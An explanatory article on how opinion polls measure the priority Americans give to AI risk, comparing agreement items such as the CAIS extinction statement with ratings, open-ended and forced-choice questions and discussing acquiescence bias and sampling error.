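# How survey questions measure the priority people give to AI risk

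## What a poll can mean by priority

Poll results on public concern about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) depend heavily on the method used to measure it. The risks range from lost jobs to AI systems that escape human control or cause human extinction. In autumn 2026, about 8 in 10 American adults considered it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control, as Labow reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) for AP-NORC, a polling center run by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC. About 35% counted AI among the most important issues for their vote, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). Only 1% named technology of any kind as the country's most important problem, in the September figures of Gallup's *Most Important Problem*.

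A campaigner for AI regulation could cite the 8 in 10 and a skeptical party strategist could cite the 1%, and both would be quoting accurately. This confusion arises because pollsters and their readers use "priority" to mean at least five different things: believing that a risk is real, worrying about it, supporting action against it, thinking of it unprompted, and ranking it above other causes.

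### Five meanings of concern

Belief is a judgment about how likely the harm is. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) measured it among people attending a Harvard talk on AI and extinction. Attendees chose one of seven probability ranges, from under 5% to above 95%, for AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. They were asked to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Such conditions are common and easy to overlook. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that half of Americans think significant harm to humanity is very likely if companies develop advanced AI without proper safeguards. Someone who expects those safeguards can give that answer and still think the harm is unlikely.

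Worry is a feeling, and it may not match how likely a person thinks the harm is. Some people dread flying even though they know planes are safe, and others expect a disaster but rarely think about it. Pollsters usually measure worry with a scale from "not at all worried" to "extremely worried".

Support for action is a view about what somebody, usually a government, ought to do. In a Fox News poll of registered voters, 40% called it extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation and another 37% called it very urgent, as Balara reported in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026). Support for action can be much more common than belief that the risk is high. Kestin and Soares matched the answers of 89 people who completed their survey both before and after a talk about the danger. Beforehand, 57% put the risk at 40% or higher, yet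 93% agreed that reducing it should be a global priority, so at least 36% supported the aim while putting the risk below 40%. Those views are consistent, since many people would want action against even a one-in-ten chance of extinction. These people had chosen to attend the talk, so their percentages are no guide to the general public. But the same people answered both questions, so the gap between belief and support is hard to explain by a difference in samples.

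Some questions include a trade-off. EconoTimes reported that 86% of adults in a September poll by Quinnipiac University supported independent safety standards for AI even if these slowed development. Fox News found that 8 in 10 voters favored developing AI carefully, while 2 in 10 preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Respondents who chose caution gave up faster AI development, but they did not have to take money from hospitals or attention from the cost of living.

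Salience is how readily an issue comes to mind without prompting. People are reminded of high prices whenever they buy groceries, but someone with firm views on human extinction may think about it only when an interviewer raises the subject.

Priority, in the strict sense, is how a person ranks an issue against others when attention or money is limited. A respondent can believe in twenty risks, worry about all of them and want action on each, but can rank only one first, and moving an issue up the list means moving another down.

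### The question formats

An agreement item asks whether respondents agree or disagree with a statement. The best-known one about AI comes from a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, published on May 30, 2023 for experts to sign. The statement, as given in CAIS's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), is that "mitigating" the risk of extinction from AI ought to be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks", with pandemics and nuclear war as examples. The signatories included the Turing Award-winning computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of leading AI companies, among them Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

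In a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), CAIS wrote that people can find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks and that a short statement might open up discussion. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, told the broadcaster ABC that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are", as Vincent reported in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*. A statement meant to do that has to be easy to sign. The CAIS statement calls AI risk *a* priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but it doesn't rank the three or mention what would have to be given up. Pollsters have since used the same words as an agreement item. In Kestin and Soares's version, respondents answer on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Agreement shows support for action and probably some belief in the risk. Although the item contains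 the word "priority", it doesn't measure priority in the strict sense, because respondents don't rank AI risk against anything else.

In a rating, respondents judge one issue at a time on a scale, and any number of issues can score high. A survey might ask, for example, "How important is it for the government to keep AI under human control: extremely, very, somewhat, not very or not at all important?" What a rating measures depends on the words of the scale. "Worried" measures worry, while "urgent" or "important for the government" measures support for action. AP-NORC's 8 in 10 comes from a rating in which respondents judged only possible aims of the government's approach to AI. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) could therefore compare control of AI with protecting workers, which scored about as high, and with competing against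 China, which a little under half rated highly, but not with health care or inflation. The 35% figure does compare AI with such issues, but voters could count several issues among the most important, and 85% of them counted the economy.

Respondents answer an open-ended question in their own words, and the pollster then sorts the answers into categories. The most relevant example here is the most important problem question. Gallup has long asked it about the problems "facing this country today", as quoted in FOX 13 News' *Here's what most Americans say the country's top problem is*. The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked registered voters a near-identical question in October: "What do you think is the most important problem facing the U.S. today?" Answers depend on salience as well as priority, because respondents have to think of AI before they can choose it. Someone who would place it third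 on a printed list may never think of it. Results also depend on how the pollster sorts the answers. The Economist/YouGov published 17 named categories and an "other" group, and none of the 17 was AI or technology.

Forced choice covers any question in which picking one issue means not picking another. It includes single choices from a list, choices between pairs, and full rankings. A common form is "Which three of these issues will matter most to you when you vote?" Respondents don't have to recall issues, because the list supplies them, but they have to leave something out, because the number of picks is fixed. Forced choice therefore measures priority, but only among the issues the pollster listed. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) used this form in a survey of senior congressional staff, who had to predict the three issues that would matter most to voters. Inflation was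 picked by 93% of them and "Artificial intelligence/data centers" by 6%. The second option combines a global technology with a dispute over local building projects, so even a clear ranking can leave doubt about what people ranked.

In a budget-allocation task, respondents divide a fixed sum or number of points among causes, as in "Divide $100 of public money among these ten causes." This also measures priority, and unlike a ranking, it shows how far apart the causes are. Of two people who both rank AI fourth, one may give it $15 and the other nothing.

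### One hundred people and ten issues

Different question formats can give very different results even when everyone answers sincerely. Suppose 100 people each rank ten issues and regard their top five as priorities. AI comes first for one person, fourth for 70, and eighth for the other 29. A poll asking whether AI is a priority would find that 71% say yes, while a poll asking for the single most important issue would find that 1% name AI. Both figures accurately reflect the same rankings.

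There is a less comfortable side to this. The same pair of figures would also appear if the 70 people ranked AI second instead of fourth, although AI would then stand much higher in their priorities. The two groups differ only when pollsters ask something else:

| Question put to the hundred people | AI fourth for 70 | AI second for 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Is AI a priority? (yes) | 71% | 71% |
| Which one issue is most important? (AI) | 1% | 1% |
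| Which three issues are most important? (AI among them) | 1% | 71% |
| Which matters more, AI or another issue drawn at random? (AI) | 54% | 70% |

So a high agreement figure and a tiny first-place figure don't show where people place an issue in the middle of the ranking, which is what is disputed for AI. The question about three issues separates the two groups sharply here, but only because its cutoff happens to fall between second and fourth place. The pairwise question doesn't depend on a cutoff. A person who ranks AI second prefers it to eight of the nine other issues, and one who ranks it fourth prefers it to six, so the result changes with every change in rank.

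Even a full ranking does not determine how much money AI would get. In the group where 70 people put it fourth, AI would get about 11% of all points if everyone gave ten points to their top issue, nine to the next and so on down to one. It would get about 5% of the money if everyone gave half their money to their top issue, half of what was left to the next, and so on.

Real polls show the same dependence on the number of picks. *Voters Say*, from the Republican-aligned polling group America's New Majority Project, found that 26% of voters picked the cost of living as their top issue, while 57% put it in their top three. If two extra picks more than double the figure for the leading issue, the figure for an issue that people tend to rank fourth or fifth can grow many times over. Agreement figures may still contain errors, since some people may agree with a statement about AI out of politeness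 or haste, but the gap between a large majority and 1% is not in itself evidence that they do.

### Sampling error and weighting

Chance also affects poll results, though much less, because pollsters interview only a sample and another sample would give slightly different percentages. If the margin of sampling error is ±3 points, about 95 in 100 samples drawn the same way would give a result within 3 points of what interviewing everyone would give.

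Some groups answer polls less often than others, so pollsters weight the answers, counting people from underrepresented groups more heavily until the sample resembles the population. AP-NORC (2026) matches its samples to the country on age, gender, region, race and ethnicity, education, and vote in the 2024 presidential election. The correction has a price, because unequal weights make a sample less precise than its size suggests. Statisticians call the factor by which they inflate the variance the design effect. For a result *p* from *n* interviews, the margin is

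1.96 × √(design effect × *p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

Marist Poll's *Methodology* (2026) reports a sample of 1,289 registered voters and a design effect of 1.82, which makes the weighted sample about as precise as an unweighted random sample of 708. For a result of 50%, where the margin is widest, the margin-of-error formula gives the ±3.7 points that Marist reports. For a result of 1%, it gives roughly ±0.7 points, so chance cannot plausibly explain a gap between 1% and 35%, let alone 80%.

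ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos (2026) caution that sampling error is not the only cause of differences between polls, and note that their own move from telephone to online interviews may have shifted some answers. Their October poll had a margin of error of ±2 points for all 2,545 adults and ±2.8 points for each half of the sample. When pollsters compare two wordings of a question by giving one to each half, the difference between the results has a margin of about ±4 points, so a smaller gap may be due to chance.

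## Polls that ask for agreement with a statement about AI extinction

Three days after CAIS published its statement in 2023, the think tank Rethink Priorities began asking Americans whether they agreed with it. At least three later surveys used the same sentence, and the share who agreed ranged from about 40% to 96%. This range is weak evidence of changes in opinion, because the surveys reached very different people: American adults, voters, Harvard undergraduates and the audience at a talk on AI and extinction.

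### Four surveys of the same sentence

Jamie Elsey and David Moss (2023), in *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction*, estimated that 59% of American adults agreed with the statement, 26% disagreed and 12% were neutral. The remaining 3% or so presumably had no opinion. They surveyed 2,407 people on June 2 and 3, 2023, through Prolific, a website where volunteers take surveys for small payments. The invitation described "A survey about current attitudes" and didn't mention AI, so people worried about AI had no special reason to join. To correct for differences between these volunteers and the country as a whole, Elsey and Moss modeled how answers varied with traits such as age, education and party, then used census data to estimate what all adults would have answered. Rethink Priorities paid for the poll.

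The same respondents sounded much less alarmed on other questions. About 68% of adults worried at most "only a little bit" about AI in their daily lives, so at least 27% agreed with the statement without worrying much. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 15%, but the most common answer was about 1%, and 13% of people put the chance at zero.

In July 2023, YouGov asked 1,001 American voters whether they agreed with the statement, and 70% did, according to the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) announcement *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI*. AIPI commissioned the poll and has a stake in the result, because it campaigns for a cautious approach to AI and set out in the announcement to "both gauge and shape public opinion". The announcement doesn't break down the other 30%.

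The 11-point difference between 59% and 70% doesn't show that concern grew in six weeks, because one poll covered adults and the other voters, and the answer options may have differed too. In another survey, AIPI offered two degrees of agreement, two of disagreement and "not sure", with no neutral answer. If it did the same in July, people who would have picked the midpoint had to agree, disagree or say they were not sure. Among adults in the Rethink Priorities poll who either agreed or disagreed, 69% agreed.

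*Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (Hirabayashi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) found that about 40% of the Harvard undergraduates surveyed in April 2024 agreed with the statement. The student government commissioned the survey, and a student AI safety group helped to run it. Of the 326 students who responded, 273 passed a reading check that told them to pick "Disagree" for a sentence about alien abduction. The scale ran from "Strongly Disagree" to "Strongly Agree" with "Neutral" in the middle and no "don't know", so the other 60% includes everyone who was undecided. Age may explain part of the low figure, since Elsey and Moss also found the most disagreement among people aged 18 to 24, although they estimated that a majority agreed even in that group. Interest in AI probably raised the figure, since computer science students were overrepresented and students who had taken a course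 on AI were more likely to agree.

The Harvard students could also describe their biggest concerns about generative AI in their own words after reading the CAIS statement, which should have made extinction easier to think of. Even so, only 9 of the 134 answers that Hirabayashi and colleagues categorized were about extinction, while 44 were about job loss.

The highest figures come from the Harvard talk in March 2026, where Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience. Soares, who gave the talk, is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, and co-wrote the book under discussion, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Agreement rose from 93% before the talk to 96% after, and strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%. Overall agreement had little room to rise, so the change shows mainly in how strongly people agreed. Some respondents may also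 have felt pressure to please the speaker, although their answers were anonymous.

| Survey | Respondents | Answer options | Agree | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elsey and Moss, June 2023 | 2,407 US adults | Agree–disagree scale with a neutral point | 59% | 26% disagree, 12% neutral |
| AI Policy Institute, July 2023 | 1,001 US voters | Not in the announcement | 70% | 30%, no breakdown |
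| Hirabayashi and colleagues, April 2024 | 273 Harvard undergraduates | Five points, with "Neutral" | About 40% | About 60% neutral or disagree |
| Kestin and Soares, March 2026 | 89 people at a talk | Five points | 93% before, 96% after | 7% before, 4% after |

The two national results date from the summer of 2023, when ChatGPT was less than a year old. They are now out of date, and neither a student survey nor a poll of a self-selected audience can show current national opinion.

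### Agreeing with a statement and supporting it

Rethink Priorities also asked respondents whether they supported or opposed the statement. In this format, 58% supported it, 22% opposed it and 18% were neutral. When asked whether they agreed with it, 59% agreed, 26% disagreed and 12% were neutral. According to its notes, Rethink Priorities asked every respondent both questions and varied which came first.

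With this design, differences between two groups of people can't explain the result. But someone who has just agreed with a sentence may support it a minute later merely to be consistent. Comparing only people's answers to the first question they saw would avoid this problem, but the published figures combine both orders.

The small shift from disagreement to neutrality makes sense. Someone who finds the comparison with nuclear war overblown might disagree with the statement without opposing it, since "oppose" suggests an objection to reducing the risk at all. Neither format can reveal acquiescence, though, because a favorable answer to the same sentence counts as concern about AI in both.

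### Why some people disagreed

To find out why people disagreed with the statement, Rethink Priorities showed it to 1,101 new respondents and asked them to explain their answers. Of these respondents, 342 disagreed. Two researchers sorted their explanations into themes, and one explanation could fall under several.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 |
|---|---|
| Other problems are more important | 36% |
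| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% |
| Humans will control AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI isn't capable of such harm | 5.0% |
| The fear is science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no physical form | 0.6% |

The most common objection was about priority in the strict sense. Many of these respondents compared AI directly with the dangers in the statement ("It's not nuclear war bad", one wrote), and others named climate change, which is not in the statement. Younger respondents raised other priorities more often than older ones (43% to 28%). Respondents who made this objection often also thought AI was not yet dangerous, so some of them may have been ranking AI by how soon it could do harm.

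About 120 people, or 11% of everyone in the survey, gave this reason. They did treat the item as a comparison between causes, and they ranked AI lower. Some may still have wanted action on AI risk. One respondent called the comparison with nuclear war "a little extreme", but a person can think that and still support strict regulation. It is therefore a mistake for a poll to count such people as opponents of action.

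The researchers did not code the explanations of people who agreed, but reported that many just repeated that AI was a risk. One wrote, "It has a lot of risk potential, so it should be taken seriously." This answer gives a reason to act on AI but doesn't compare it with pandemics or nuclear war. If such answers are typical, many people who disagreed were ranking AI against other dangers, while many who agreed were judging it alone. The percentages for and against would then not measure opinion on a single question.

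These results warrant caution because the sample was not weighted to match the country's population, and people don't always know why they hold a view. Someone who dislikes alarming claims may cite climate change because it sounds like a more respectable reason.

### The wording of the statement

Much of this ambiguity comes from the word "alongside". Moss, who wrote up the follow-up for Rethink Priorities, noted that respondents might take it to mean that AI is just as important as pandemics and nuclear war, that it is in roughly the same class, or only that it belongs somewhere in a portfolio of risks. Even specialists describe agreement in different ways. Hirabayashi and colleagues write in their abstract that 40% of students want AI extinction risk treated "with the same urgency as pandemics and nuclear war", but in a caption to a chart of the same question, agreement means only that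 the risk "should be taken seriously", which a person could easily accept while rejecting the stronger claim.

The comparison could also push answers in either direction. Most people already recognize pandemics and nuclear war as dangers, and in 2023 memories of COVID-19 were fresh. Placing AI beside them may make it seem more serious, or may lead people to disagree because they think AI doesn't belong there. The follow-up shows that some people react the second way, but it can't show which reaction is more common because every respondent saw the comparison.

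The statement is easy to agree with because "mitigating" doesn't specify who should act or what they should do. Someone who wants a few more researchers and someone who wants to shut down every large data center can both agree with it. Elsey and Moss warned that people who agreed with the statement might not support policies that would make AI risk a comparable priority. They added that people might also support concrete measures while rejecting the comparison.

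The article "a" matters because it puts no limit on the number of priorities. A respondent could agree with the same sentence about AI, asteroid impacts, engineered viruses and climate change. If a pollster tested twenty risks this way and 59% agreed with each version, the figure for AI would be the same as before, but it would not be evidence that AI stood out. The agreement figure therefore needs a baseline from other risks, and none of the four surveys reported one. Even with a baseline, the results would show which risks more people accept as priorities, but not how any one person ranks them.

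Other polls from the period suggest that the missing baseline mattered. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023), which collected 28 surveys, concluded that most people agreed with the CAIS statement but worried more about nuclear war, climate change and pandemics than about AI when pollsters asked about the threats together. Many Americans therefore seem to have accepted AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war even though they considered those dangers greater.

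### Newer polls on pausing or banning superintelligence

Since 2025, pollsters have asked about more concrete proposals, often on "superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. In autumn 2025 the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 adults, and the Future of Life Institute, which wants such AI prohibited, released the results. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) shows that respondents first read a definition of "superhuman AI" as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". They also read that proponents expected enormous benefits and critics extreme risks. They then chose how such AI should be developed. About 30% answered that it never should be, another 34% wanted it proven safe and controllable first, and 16% favored developing it through normal business processes or as fast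 as possible.

Only 5% of respondents chose the fastest option in the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). In a press release from the institute, its president, Max Tegmark, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That 95% includes everyone who didn't choose the fastest option, including the roughly 11% who were content with normal business processes and people who were unsure.

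Other questions in the survey let respondents support as many approaches as they liked. Of those surveyed, 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development of advanced AI, and 64% supported an immediate pause until developers proved it safe. At least 37% must have supported both, although companies can't develop AI slowly while they have paused its development. These respondents probably meant that either policy would be better than the present one, but their answers don't show which of the two they prefer.

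Another set of answers casts doubt on how closely respondents read the items. Two-thirds (66%) rated the potential extinction of humanity a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, and 61% said the same of "transformation of human society and values", a small gap for harms that differ so much. Another 23% rated potential extinction a *bad* reason not to develop the technology. Some may have considered it too unlikely to count. Others may have picked "bad" because extinction is bad, in which case the 66% understates concern. The share who rated extinction a good reason was 79% among people who scored well on a quiz about AI and 48% among those who scored poorly, which fits either explanation.

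In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development, as Axios reported in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). In a poll of more than 1,300 likely voters by the progressive firm Data for Progress, 68% supported the proposal, according to the news site Common Dreams. Because the proposal combines two measures, the result doesn't show how many would support the ban without the pause.

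Later that month, Bryson Gillette told 1,000 registered voters that superintelligent AI would be smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% opposed companies building it. Voters expressed caution by opposing something in this poll and by supporting something in the Data for Progress poll, where 68% did so. A habit of answering favorably would lower the 58% and raise the 68%. The polls differ in too many other ways for the 10-point gap to measure that habit, but a majority took the cautious side in both.

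Support for a halt looks weaker when a milder option is available. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, adults chose one of four paces for American AI companies. 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. That month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported the same preference for slowing over stopping. Many people who support a pause when it is the only proposal offered may therefore prefer something less drastic.

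Removing answer options can also raise the share of people who choose a given answer. In the AI Policy Institute's *AIPI Survey*, an older poll of 1,053 people, 50% agreed that it would be good if AI progress "was stopped or significantly slowed", 33% disagreed and 17% weren't sure. Later in the survey, respondents had to choose between faster and slower progress, with no option to keep the pace unchanged, and 83% chose slower. That answer was easier to choose because "slower" could mean only a little slower, and undecided respondents had to pick a side.

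### Consent and cost

The level of opposition may be the most useful figure in these polls for a government deciding whether to act. In 2023, 22% of adults opposed the CAIS statement. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll, 12% opposed heavy regulation, and in Quinnipiac's 2026 poll, 9% opposed independent safety standards. The questions differ, so these figures don't show a trend, but together they suggest that a government acting on AI risk would meet little resistance in principle. Public consent may be enough for such policies, since governments regulate elevators and food additives without waiting for voters to rank them above the economy.

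Agreement items work well for tracking opinion over time. Respondents can answer one in seconds, by phone or online, without comparing ten unfamiliar problems. Pollsters can also repeat the same sentence for years, and a change in the answers would be informative even if the level of agreement overstated people's concern throughout. The CAIS statement would be a good candidate, since pollsters could compare a national poll in 2026 directly with the results from 2023.

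However, people who agree with an aim may change their minds when told what they would have to give up for it, and few of these questions mention a drawback. Quinnipiac's question about safety standards did mention one, slower AI development, but 77% of adults in the same poll wanted companies to slow down or stop anyway, so most respondents would have seen it as a benefit. A harder test would involve giving up something that many respondents want. For example, pollsters could ask whether people would accept later cures in return for safer AI, since 83% in Bryson Gillette's 2025 survey considered curing diseases a good reason to develop AI that matches human experts.

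AIPI's recent polls make voters choose, but only among AI policies. The AI Policy Institute's *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026) reports that 81% of voters in eight states with competitive Senate races preferred guardrails and 6% preferred no regulation. The institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that in June, voters picked mandatory safety standards over every alternative they saw. These results help a legislator who has already decided to work on AI, but not one who must decide between an AI bill and a housing bill. When AIPI announced its first poll in 2023, it acknowledged that AI was "less salient as a political issue than other topics".

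People can think AI is likely to cause human extinction without making AI a top priority. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters in early summer 2026, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% listed AI among their top two issues (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Only about 2% did both, since 25% held the belief without listing AI. The other 4% who listed AI did not think extinction was likely, so most of the voters who gave AI high priority probably had other harms in mind, such as lost jobs. The "don't care" in Jain's title overstates the result, because the 25% would include a voter who ranked AI third.

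## Experiments on the tendency to agree

Some people who agreed with the CAIS statement may have done so out of acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement or answer yes to a question whatever it says. Survey researchers test for this by showing a random half of the sample the original statement and the other half a reverse-keyed version, worded so that agreeing expresses the opposite view. If nobody acquiesced, the share agreeing with the original would equal the share disagreeing with the reversed version, apart from sampling error. If agreement with the original is higher, the difference, called the acquiescence gap, estimates the share of people who would have agreed with either version.

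### Why people agree regardless of content

Saris, Revilla and colleagues (2010) report in *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options* that more than a hundred studies have found respondents who agree with almost any assertion. They give three explanations, each with some evidence, including politeness and deference. Some people dislike friction and feel that disagreeing is rude. Respondents may also take a statement to be the researcher's own opinion, and those who see the researcher as their social superior may adopt it.

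The remaining explanation is that agreeing saves effort. Krosnick and Presser (2009), in *Question and Questionnaire Design*, use "optimizing" for answering with full care, which means working out what a question means, searching one's memory, forming a judgment and fitting it to the options. Few people do this for a whole questionnaire. Many start "satisficing", Krosnick's term for settling on an answer that is good enough. This favors agreement because people tend to look for reasons why a claim is true before they look for reasons why it is false. A respondent who reads that AI extinction risk should be a global priority may recall an alarming news story and click "agree" without considering whether pandemics are more pressing.

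Acquiescence should therefore be strongest on unfamiliar subjects and among people with weakly held views, who have to form an opinion on the spot rather than report one they already hold. *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) describes two experiments that asked about proposed laws few respondents, if any, could have heard of. About 30% gave an opinion anyway, but 10% or fewer did when the question offered "no opinion" as an answer.

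Not all of these people were acquiescing. The sociologists Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser, who ran the experiments, concluded that respondents guessed what a law would do from its name and answered reasonably on that basis, according to Effortmark's *Book review* (2011) of their *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys*. Many people who first saw the CAIS statement in a 2023 poll may have done something similar. A respondent who reasons that extinction is bad, so reducing the risk of it is good, has thought very little about AI but would still reject a reversed statement. Reverse-keying therefore detects people who ignore what a statement says but misses those who understand it and agree in haste.

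### Classic tests and their pitfalls

In one of Schuman and Presser's best-known tests, some respondents read a statement that individuals were more to blame than social conditions for crime and lawlessness in the United States. Others read that social conditions were more to blame. Kalton and Schuman report that 59.6% agreed with the statement blaming individuals, while only 43.2% disagreed with the one blaming social conditions. This 16.4-point difference was enough to change whether a majority appeared to blame individuals.

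Such tests depend on the two statements being true opposites, and opposites are harder to write than they seem. A 1960 study treated people as acquiescent if they agreed both that it was hardly fair to bring children into the world and that children born today had a wonderful future. According to Effortmark, Schuman and Presser pointed out that a person could reasonably disagree with both.

Survey respondents did not treat "forbid" and "not allow" as equivalent. In 1940 the pollster Elmo Roper found that 54% of Americans thought the country should forbid public speeches against democracy. When he asked another group whether it should allow them, only 25% said yes, so up to 75% would not allow them. Acquiescence would have produced the opposite pattern, with more people saying yes to forbidding than no to allowing. Presumably "forbid" sounded harsh enough to outweigh any tendency to say yes.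 Schuman and Presser found the same asymmetry three times in the 1970s, although by then Americans had become more tolerant of such speeches.

A statement can also contain an argument for itself. YouGov, which ran the July 2023 poll on the CAIS statement, tested this in Britain by giving each respondent one of three questions about the European Convention on Human Rights:

| Question | For leaving | For staying |
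|---|---|---|
| Agree or disagree: the UK should leave, to control its borders better | 38% | 41% |
| Agree or disagree: the UK should remain, to protect everyone's rights | 21% | 61% |
| Should the UK withdraw or stay? | 20% | 48% |

Support for leaving was 18 points higher with the first question than with the neutral one. YouGov attributes the difference to leading wording, but only the first question asked whether people agreed with a statement, so the tendency to agree may explain some of the difference.

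A second YouGov experiment left out the arguments. When asked whether they agreed that the British government was not doing enough to help the people of Ukraine, 22% of respondents did. Adding "or disagree" to the question made no real difference (24%). When the choice was between too little, too much and about the right amount, 17% chose "too little". That suggests five to seven points of acquiescence on a subject where many Britons already had firm views. Even here, some of the difference may come from the middle option, which only the last version had. In the experiments that Kalton and Schuman reviewed, adding a middle option raised the share of neutral answers by 10 to 49 points.

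### Agreement scales compared with direct scales

Pollsters can avoid the problem by asking directly about what they want to measure. For example, they can ask people to rate their health from excellent to bad instead of asking whether they agree that it is excellent. Saris and colleagues compared the two formats in four experiments within the European Social Survey, a large survey of random samples in many countries. Respondents answered the same questions twice, about an hour apart, in randomly assigned formats.

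The researchers then used the correlations between answers to estimate the quality of each format, meaning the share of the variation in answers that reflects real differences in opinion. Quality is the product of reliability, which random mistakes reduce, and validity, which falls when people answer according to habits that the format encourages.

| Subject | Countries | Direct scales | Agreement scales |
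|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' treatment of patients | 14 | 0.74–0.76 | 0.18–0.40 |
| Respondents' own jobs | 10 | 0.76–0.82 | 0.58–0.64 |
| How many immigrants to admit | 23 | 0.76–0.89 | 0.44–0.51 |
| Effects of immigration | 23 | 0.76–0.81 | 0.21–0.47 |

(The scale in the second row ran from "not at all true" to "very true".)

The first row leaves out a question about whether doctors keep the whole truth from their patients. Quality was poor for that question in every format, probably because most people don't know what their doctors keep from them. This matters for questions about AI extinction, because a better scale won't help if respondents have no opinion on the subject.

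Acquiescence is only one possible reason for the low scores. Some people use "strongly disagree" to express certainty and others to express an extreme view. Disagreement is also ambiguous. A person may reject "I am generally a happy person" because they are always happy, and someone might also disagree with the CAIS statement because they consider AI *more* dangerous than pandemics. Researchers cannot convert a quality score into a number of points to subtract from an agreement figure, because the score measures how well answers track opinions, not how far they lean toward "agree".

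The experiment on doctors also showed a drawback of reverse-keying. Quality was about half as high for statements that doctors "rarely" did something as for statements that they "usually" did it (0.18–0.20 against 0.37–0.40). People make more mistakes when they have to disagree with a negative statement.

### Conspiracy beliefs and careless respondents

The largest recent set of reversals comes from Hill and Roberts, in *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions* (2021, final version 2023). In six surveys in the United States and China, they asked 53 questions about rumors, conspiracy theories and political facts. For each question, they randomly assigned respondents to see either the usual wording or a negated one, such as "Pope Francis DID NOT endorse Donald Trump."

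On 52 of the 53 questions, the usual wording produced more apparent belief than the negated wording. For example, 24% agreed that ordinary people sometimes need to be "a little violent" to make sure votes are counted correctly, but only 12% disagreed with the negated version. The gap was far larger for a true statement. 64% agreed that the FBI director had told Congress about new emails on Hillary Clinton's server shortly before the 2016 election, but 22% disagreed with the negated version. Gaps were generally wider in China, where many of the American rumors would have been unfamiliar, and reached 43 points for the claim that Barack Obama was born abroad.

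When Hill and Roberts kept only the 35 questions that they could reverse cleanly by adding or removing "not", the average bias was slightly larger, so imperfectly reversed questions don't seem to explain the results.

The quality of the respondents explains more of the tendency to agree. In *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein (2026) confirmed that the bias could inflate estimates of some conspiracy beliefs by more than 50%. They also noticed that 14 people whose education the survey platform had recorded as −3105, its code for "none of the above", had distorted the results on education. Without them, acquiescence was highest among people who claimed postgraduate degrees, although decades of research had found it highest among the least educated.

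To find out why, they repeated the experiment in August 2025 with 2,193 people from Lucid, the cheap online marketplace that had supplied the original American sample, and 3,036 from Bovitz, a higher-quality panel. The average gap, which had been 14.7 points in the original data, was 11.7 points on Lucid but only 4.9 on Bovitz, where education made no difference to it. On a question about a 2024 rumor that immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating pets, the gap was almost 25 points among Lucid respondents who claimed postgraduate degrees. No educational group on Bovitz showed a significant gap on that question.

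Cruz and colleagues conclude that inattentive and fraudulent respondents created the education pattern. Someone who lies about having a doctorate to qualify for paid surveys probably doesn't read the questions carefully either. About 41% of the Lucid respondents passed every attention check, compared with 66% on Bovitz. The checks reduced the problem, but the false education pattern persisted among those who passed.

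Low-cost online polls about AI are open to the same errors, especially when pollsters report results for small groups. If a cheap panel finds that self-described machine learning engineers are unusually afraid of AI, some of those respondents may not be engineers. Bovitz is also an online panel, so being online does not make a panel low quality. These results also don't measure data quality at Prolific, which supplied Rethink Priorities' 2023 sample, or at YouGov.

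### A simple correction

A pollster who has tested both versions of a statement can estimate how many people hold the view. Let *F* be the share who agree with the original and *R* the share who agree with the reversal. Suppose a share *a* of respondents agrees with anything, and a share π of everyone else holds the view in the original statement. Then

*F* = *a* + (1 − *a*)π

*R* = *a* + (1 − *a*)(1 − π)

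Adding the two equations gives *F* + *R* = 1 + *a*, so

*a* = *F* + *R* − 1

π = (*F* − *a*) / (1 − *a*)

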